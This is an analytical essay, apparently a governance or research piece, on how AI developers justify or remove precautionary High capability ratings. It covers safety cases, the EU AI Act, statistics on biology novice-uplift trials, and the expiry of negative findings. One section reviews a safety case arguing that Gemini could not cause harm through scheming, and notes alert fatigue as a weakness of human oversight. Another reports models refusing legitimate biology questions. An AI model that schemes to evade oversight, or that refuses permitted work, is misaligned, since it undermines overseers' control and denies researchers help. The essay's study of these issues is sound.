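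A developer that wants to rate a model below High needs an argument strong enough to bring *p* below the cutoff. Researchers have studied such arguments as safety cases, which use structured reasoning and evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies have long written them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

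In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for a cybersecurity safety case based on an inability argument. Its main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support this. The first is that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

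These claims are very broad. One successful attack in a realistic setting would disprove the claim about conventional attacks, but a developer could record thousands of failed attacks without proving it. Feakins and colleagues also object that the template gives evidence for the claim about new kinds of attack but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how confidence accumulates in a small part of this template. The part has seven components, and the conclusion needs all of them. If the components are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each one. For 95% confidence overall, each component needs

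0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. If a developer were 90% sure of each component, which would be impressive for most claims about AI, its confidence in the whole argument would be only 48%. To get below the 2% cutoff in the example by this route, it would need about 99.7% for each.

A 5% doubt about an argument leaves open at most a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. The actual chance may be lower, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Barrett and colleagues also note that several independent arguments for the same claim might work better than one long chain. Even so, the calculation explains how a developer can become unable to rule out a capability well before the model has it.

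The template's claims are also stronger than the decision rule requires. A developer only has to show that the chance of High capability is below the cutoff, not that the model poses no risk. Barrett and colleagues discuss a similar choice between making a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker one with more. They point out that carmakers and aircraft software companies have industry standards for how much safety work is enough, while AI developers have to decide for themselves.

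Outsiders have tested one inability case in detail. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). They reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that Gemini lacked at least one.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. Neither accident involved deception, and a model with access to important systems might cause similar harm without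 stealth.

OpenAI's earlier findings that models were below High in cybersecurity relied on a similar assumption, that a High model needs three separate skills. Such an assumption makes it much easier to show that a model lacks High capability, but a single counterexample can undermine the whole case.

The reviewers also judged how well Google DeepMind's test results supported its conclusions. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked this ability in real use. The finding on gpt-oss-120b depends on a similar inference, that a model with poor scores on laboratory questions would not meaningfully help novices.

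Google DeepMind stated the assumptions behind its case unusually clearly, and the reviewers could criticise the case in detail because the company had published it. Their criticisms show how hard it is to establish that a model lacks a capability. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release, so their criticisms do not show that it made a bad decision.

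### The burden of proof under European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose a systemic risk, but it has the burden of proof, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

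This presumption determines which models come under the stricter rules, but not what each one can do. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, covers the next step, deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Signatories must set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable.

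The code puts the general burden of proof on developers, since a company has to justify proceeding. But it does not include Anthropic's old rule that a model counts as over a capability threshold whenever the evidence is unclear. A company could instead argue that its safeguards are good enough whatever the model can do, or that its safety margin already allows for the uncertainty.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) offers its precautionary ratings as an example of such a margin. This is a reasonable way to meet the requirement, but OpenAI decides how wide the margin should be.

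### Whether the rating still informs readers

Readers learn less about a model from a rating that a company gives without proof. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas". In the next sentence, it said that the model "may have reached" an early-warning alert threshold. These are very different claims, because Google DeepMind sets its alerts below the critical level.

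Confusion about ratings can also make it harder to hold a company to its promises. A reader discussing *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The reader wondered whether this distinction meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment when it released Claude Opus 4.

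This is a good objection to combining the evidence and the response in one label, but not to the precaution itself. A company could publish the safeguard level separately from its estimate of the probability that the model has High capability. Readers would learn more from an honest range, such as 10% to 40%, than from either "treated as High" or "no definitive evidence". A "not crossed" rating for a model close to the threshold, such as o3, isn't very informative either.

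### Choosing precaution when it is cheap

Developers may be cautious mainly when caution has few drawbacks for them. OpenAI's decisions on GPT-5 thinking, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy fit this pattern. Astra is the main counterexample, because OpenAI admitted doubt even though this delayed its work.

A higher *C* should raise the cutoff, but it should not influence *p*. A company can prevent that influence by writing down its estimate of the capability before it considers what the safeguards would cost.

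Another problem is that developers partly control *C*. A company that never prepares safeguards will always find them expensive at the last minute, and could then cite its own delay as a reason not to apply them. It would be fairer to count only what the safeguards would have cost if the company had started work when it first expected to need them, as OpenAI's framework requires.

### Repeated warnings

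If companies keep announcing dangers that they never confirm, people may stop paying attention. The decision rule makes such announcements likely. With a 2% cutoff, a company would be right to apply High safeguards to 50 unrelated models that each had just over a 2% chance of being High, although only about one of them would be.

A false alarm of this kind is less damaging than a false fire alarm, because automatic safeguards keep working even if the public loses interest. Safeguards that rely on people are at greater risk. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case include alert fatigue among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight, and OpenAI relies on its staff to check serious alarms about Astra.

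OpenAI's biology rating has become routine because the company repeats it with each model. It could reduce this effect by announcing only changes in its estimate. The warning about Astra still drew attention, probably because it concerned a new level and OpenAI soon followed it with a finding.

### Costs to biologists

The safeguards also block help for people with legitimate reasons to ask for it. OpenAI's models sometimes refuse questions even in its own biology tests. On the tacit knowledge test, which follows the stages of making a weapon, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a partial, safe answer to 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI gave both models the same biology rating, so how often a model withholds help depends heavily on how OpenAI trains it.

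On OpenAI's other biology tests, including TroubleshootingBench, the figure was below 4% for every model compared in February 2026. By September, counting refusals as correct raised GPT-6 Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench by about 15 percentage points. Refusals had therefore become much more common on questions a working biologist might ask.

Test questions are only a rough guide to real use. Some of these procedures involve viruses, so some of the refusals may be justified. GPT-5.6 Sol also answered nearly all of SecureBio's harmless prompts. There are no published figures for how often researchers fail to get help they need or how much work they lose, so nobody can estimate *C* well.

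Exemptions help some legitimate users more than others. Anthropic offers them to organisations it has an established relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, security and history of following its rules. A large laboratory can probably meet these conditions more easily than a student or a small institute. Anthropic expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of use, but its report on the protections does not give a false-alarm rate.

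The people burdened by the safeguards also have little say in the decision. A company may underestimate *C* because it loses only some goodwill when its model refuses a biologist, while the biologist may lose weeks of work. This is a good reason to measure refusals of legitimate requests and publish the results, but a weaker reason to remove the safeguards, because even a much larger *C* would leave the cutoff low if the possible harm is a serious epidemic.

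### Developers as judges of their own case

A burden of proof means little if the company that bears it also judges whether it has been met. OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own tests, interpret the results and decide how much evidence is enough. A precautionary rule helps somewhat, because the company can no longer rely on a lack of evidence and has to make a claim that others can criticise. But the company can still accept a weak claim from its own staff.

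Outside review has so far been limited. METR, for example, reviewed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b but not the final rating. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case went further and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's tendency to look for evidence that it was safe. This approach could also be useful for precautionary ratings. One team could argue that a model is High and another that it is not, and someone outside the company could decide between them.

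Companies may reply that they cannot wait for such a process. The Google DeepMind review took six people three months, each working about one day a week. Working full time, they could have finished it in about three weeks, slightly less time than OpenAI took to reach its finding on Astra. But the reviewers had little contact with the company, and a proper exchange of objections and replies would take longer.

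## What evidence could remove a precautionary rating

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that laboratory studies might eventually change its precautionary High rating of GPT-6 Astra in biology. Its framework does not specify what such a study would have to show. Under the decision rule, the evidence would have to lower the probability of High capability to below the point where the benefits of the safeguards stop outweighing their drawbacks. That point was 2% in the example for a hosted model.

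In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the most relevant trial so far. Participants had to do real laboratory work, whereas those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own trials answered questions or wrote plans.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half were studying biological subjects, so the group fit OpenAI's definition of a novice fairly well.

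The participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The first of five tasks was learning to measure small volumes of liquid. They then attempted three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA.

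In a randomized trial, 76 people could use the internet without AI tools, and 77 could use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The judges did not know who had used a model. Claude Opus 4, which was available throughout, and GPT-5, which was available for the last two weeks, already had precautionary ratings or would soon get them.

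| Task completed | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

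Slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI models than without them. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although cell culture came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant, at 79.7% with models and 62.5% without. The group with models also finished that task about six days earlier.

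Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

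The participants found the models less useful than they had hoped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with access to the models lost confidence in them as the weeks went on.

### The same question on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-based tasks, had a very different result. It gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models answered about 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

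The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high as that of novices without models, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts without AI help scored 22.2%.

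The study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the laboratory trial. Ten people without science backgrounds answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed pattern. Only the programming tasks used random assignment. But the gap is too large for these flaws to explain easily, and novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

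The exception was a long virology task for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper. People with models scored 53%, compared with 58% for people without them. Much of the models' benefit may therefore come from finding the right source.

Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Together, the studies suggest that these models greatly improved novices' answers to questions but improved their laboratory work only modestly, if at all. This is a problem for OpenAI's biology ratings, which depend largely on questions.

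### How developers and forecasters responded

No developer appears to have changed a rating because of the laboratory trial. OpenAI has kept treating its models as High in biology since the trial's publication, and Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. Both decisions were reasonable because the trial covered models that the companies were already replacing. The result does give some support to OpenAI's earlier finding that o3 was below High.

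Forecasters changed their minds only slightly. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI models.

Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the real figures, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged, and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

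METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, called it very informative but warned against judging risk by any such trial alone. It also recommended that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, which is close to OpenAI's readiness argument for GPT-5 thinking.

### Why a null result is not proof of absence

A null result, in which researchers find no statistically significant difference, can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. The interval around the result helps to distinguish these possibilities. In the laboratory trial, the interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting novices' success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

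The trial had low statistical power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Small trials with no successes at all are easy to misread. Suppose that 30 novices use a model and every one of them fails. If each had a true chance *p* of success, the probability of 30 failures is

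(1 − p)^30

This falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 9.5%. The general shortcut is called the rule of three: after no successes among *n* people, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about

3 / n

If none of the 30 people in a trial succeed, the upper limit on the success rate is 10%, so the trial cannot rule out that almost one novice in ten would succeed with the model. To lower the limit to 1%, a developer would need about 300 people and no successes.

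Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a recent example of reading too much into a null result. In a small trial, novices planned with either Beam, the company's new open-weight model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The difference in results was not statistically significant, so Reflection AI concluded that Beam gave no material uplift. The trial supports that conclusion only if its confidence interval excludes any increase large enough to matter. It also compared Beam with another AI model, not with older tools. Reflection AI's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

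### Setting a harmful margin first

Equivalence testing is a better way to show that an effect is small. Before the trial, researchers set a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter. They conclude that the effect is small only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. For a dangerous capability, only the upper limit has to fall below the margin, because a model that makes novices perform worse does not add to the danger.

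The laboratory trial's upper limit is 2.62, so it would fail this test if the harmful margin were a doubling of the success rate and pass if it were a tripling. It would also pass under the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic used for its trial of written plans, but a threshold for plan scores may be wrong for laboratory success. The result therefore depends on the margin, so researchers have to choose it before they see the data.

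OpenAI has not chosen a margin for how much help from a model counts as "meaningful", so no trial of any size can currently show that a model's help falls short of it. Publishing a margin would take OpenAI very little effort, and it would have to do so before outsiders could check whether a trial justified removing the rating.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without a model, that the model really makes no difference, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of excluding a rise to 10%. Using a 95% interval, they need roughly this many people in each group:

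n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.05² ≈ 300

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The last term, 0.05², is the square of the increase they want to exclude.

This is the number for excluding an increase of five percentage points. Excluding a doubling is harder because the trial also has to estimate the 5%, and the true figure might be 3% or 8%. A calculation on the ratio gives

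n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (0.95 / 0.05) / (ln 2)² ≈ 620

A developer would therefore need 600 to 1,250 people in total, four to eight times as many as Active Site recruited.

According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, the larger trial would cost about $7 million to $15 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because METR reports that most of the costs are fixed. A large AI company could afford the trial, but finding people who can run it may be harder.

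Researchers could also make the trial more efficient by giving participants more time or choosing easier tasks. If 20% succeeded without a model, about 130 people in each group would be enough to rule out a doubling of that rate. But if the tasks are too easy, researchers learn less about the difficult work a novice must do to build a weapon.

### How far a null result should lower the estimate

A null result should still lower a developer's estimate, by an amount that depends on how likely that result would be if the model had crossed the threshold. Let *p* be the probability of High capability before the trial, *a* the chance of a null result if the model is High, and *b* the chance of one if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability afterwards is

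pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Take an invented starting estimate of 30%. Suppose a small trial gives a null result 60% of the time if the model is High and 95% of the time if it is not. After a null result, the estimate is

0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 21%

A much stronger trial might give a null result only 5% of the time if the model is High. After a null result from that trial, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.015 / 0.68, or about 2.2%, that the model is High.

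| Trial | Chance of a null result if High | Estimate after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial (invented) | 60% | 21% |
| 2025 trial, if High means twice the odds of success | 64% | 22% |
| 2025 trial, if High means three times the odds | 27% | 11% |
| Much stronger trial (invented) | 5% | 2.2% |

The two middle rows use the power Hong and colleagues calculated for their trial. Using it here assumes that success on the core tasks is a good measure of High capability, which nobody has shown. If success on those tasks is a poor measure, a null result is more likely even when the model is High, and the estimate should fall less.

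Even the strongest trial in the table leaves the estimate just above the 2% cutoff. The estimate would fall below the cutoff if the chance of a null result from a High model were 4.5% instead of 5%. Repeating the small trial would be slow, since a developer would need seven independent null results in a row to get below the cutoff.

If the safeguards were ten times as burdensome, the cutoff would be 20%. One small trial would then bring the estimate almost down to the cutoff, and a second would bring it below. A developer can therefore justify removing a more burdensome precaution with weaker evidence. The biology safeguards have become a fairly light burden for OpenAI, so it would need very strong evidence to justify removing them.

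### Removing the rating with a larger trial

A large trial is the most direct way to justify a lower rating, but it would have to bring out the model's full ability. Its results depend on both what the model can do and how well people use it. In the 2025 trial, all participants had only four hours of training with chatbots, and 40% of the group given models never uploaded an image, although pictures of cells or equipment might have helped them troubleshoot. METR suggests that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or with better tools built on the same model.

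Some evidence against this explanation is that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But the estimate was imprecise, and people who were struggling may have used the models more. A persuasive trial would give participants a helpful-only model with the best available tools and train them for much longer. It should also report the best users' results separately, since a real attacker may be more persistent than the average paid volunteer.

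The 2025 trial made the work easier than a real attack in other respects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to join the tasks into one project, so Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or rebuilt a virus by themselves. Because the trial left out those stages, it also could not measure any help the models give with acquiring materials or planning a whole project, which Anthropic's trial had measured. A trial meant to justify removing the rating would have to cover those stages too.

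### Showing that the tests are poor proxies

OpenAI could instead argue that its biology tests do not predict success in the laboratory. The 2025 trial supports this argument. Novices with o3 and several other models were not significantly better at laboratory work, even though o3 had beaten most expert virologists on written questions.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI said that existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of daily work. The new tasks measure how well a model interprets raw data, so they may be a better proxy, but they do not measure what a novice can do with the model's help.

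Discrediting the tests would weaken the case that a model is High without showing that it is below High. Suppose high test scores had raised a developer's estimate of the probability that the model is High from 10% to 30%. If the developer then learned that the scores were meaningless, its estimate should return to 10%, still well above the 2% cutoff.

The argument that high scores do not show that a model can help a novice would also weaken OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High. OpenAI used the same kind of test to reach that conclusion, and low scores may not rule out the ability to help a novice.

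Calibrating the tests against laboratory results would be more useful than discrediting them. Researchers could give weaker and stronger models to different groups and see whether the models' test scores predict the groups' success in the laboratory. The 2025 trial could not do this because everyone in the AI group had access to all the models. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the tests that companies run on every model in between. If test scores reliably predicted laboratory success, a developer could justify a rating for a new model without a new trial.

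### Changing the threshold or the baseline

OpenAI can also remove a rating by changing what High means or by dropping a category. In April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework because the risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. It no longer needed to rate models for persuasion, and the change required no new evidence about what they could do.

A change to the baseline would be less obvious. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while the control group in the 2025 trial used the 2025 internet with AI tools blocked. Online videos and published methods have probably improved since 2021, so a modern control group may do better than one with 2021 tools. If so, the trial underestimates uplift as OpenAI defines it.

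Suppose 4% of novices would succeed with 2021 tools, 6% with today's internet and 8% with a model. OpenAI's definition uses the 2021 baseline, so the model doubles the success rate. A trial whose control group used today's internet would show an increase of only a third. Researchers could narrow this gap by blocking pages and videos published after 2021, though they could not recreate the old search engines exactly.

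If OpenAI moved the baseline to the present, more models would fall below High even though they gave novices just as much help. Moving it would also bring back the problem of small increases, which the fixed baseline solves.

There are legitimate reasons to change a threshold. METR points out that the trial measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. OpenAI could use that figure to define meaningful help as, for example, an increase of ten percentage points on a fixed set of tasks. But it should set the number before it knows which models would pass. Otherwise outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the threshold to correct a flaw or to suit a model.

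### The marginal-risk clause

The framework lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, which would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did. This would not remove a precautionary rating. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

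OpenAI could use the clause to change the safeguards so that the model answers more of biologists' questions, which may be what biologists care about most, but it would still have to treat the model as High.

OpenAI would also find the clause hard to use in biology. Before relaxing its safeguards, it would have to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor's model has High capability, which it has been unable to confirm for its own models after more than a year of testing. Showing that the competitor's model might have High capability does not seem to be enough, even though that possibility was enough for OpenAI to apply safeguards to its own models.

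### Why negative results expire

A demonstration that a model has High capability remains valid as long as people can use the model, because the 2021 baseline is fixed. But a negative result holds only until someone finds a better way to use the model or a developer releases a stronger one. METR counted four new leading models during the weeks the trial ran.

A closer look at the 2025 trial suggests that its result may already be out of date. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments and method. This choice needs no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help with it.

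The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right fragments, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, so the participants' lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle.

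According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If a newer model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the group (32%) would have completed the task instead of 12 (16%). This is a rough upper estimate. The true effect would probably be smaller, because people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been better in the laboratory.

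Forecasters expect slower progress. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before the notebooks were analyzed, and repeating the trial would show which view is closer to the truth.

Even a small chance that a new model has crossed the threshold can undo most of what a good trial achieved. Suppose a strong trial has brought the estimate for one model down to 2.2%, and there is a 5% chance that its successor is High if the first model was not. The estimate for the successor is then

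0.022 + 0.978 × 0.05 ≈ 7%

Google DeepMind's alert levels leave room for models to improve before the next test. A developer that lowers a rating could also allow for improvement by stating in advance when the finding will lapse, such as after six months or when a successor scores clearly higher on the calibrated tests.

The safeguards can stay in place during a trial, so a slow trial does not put the public at greater risk. But a company may have replaced the model by the time it has the result. The 2025 trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months later. OpenAI settled the doubt about Astra's cyber capability in 25 days because its testers could watch the model succeed. To remove a biology rating, OpenAI would have to show that a model gives too little help to matter, and do so before the next model arrives.
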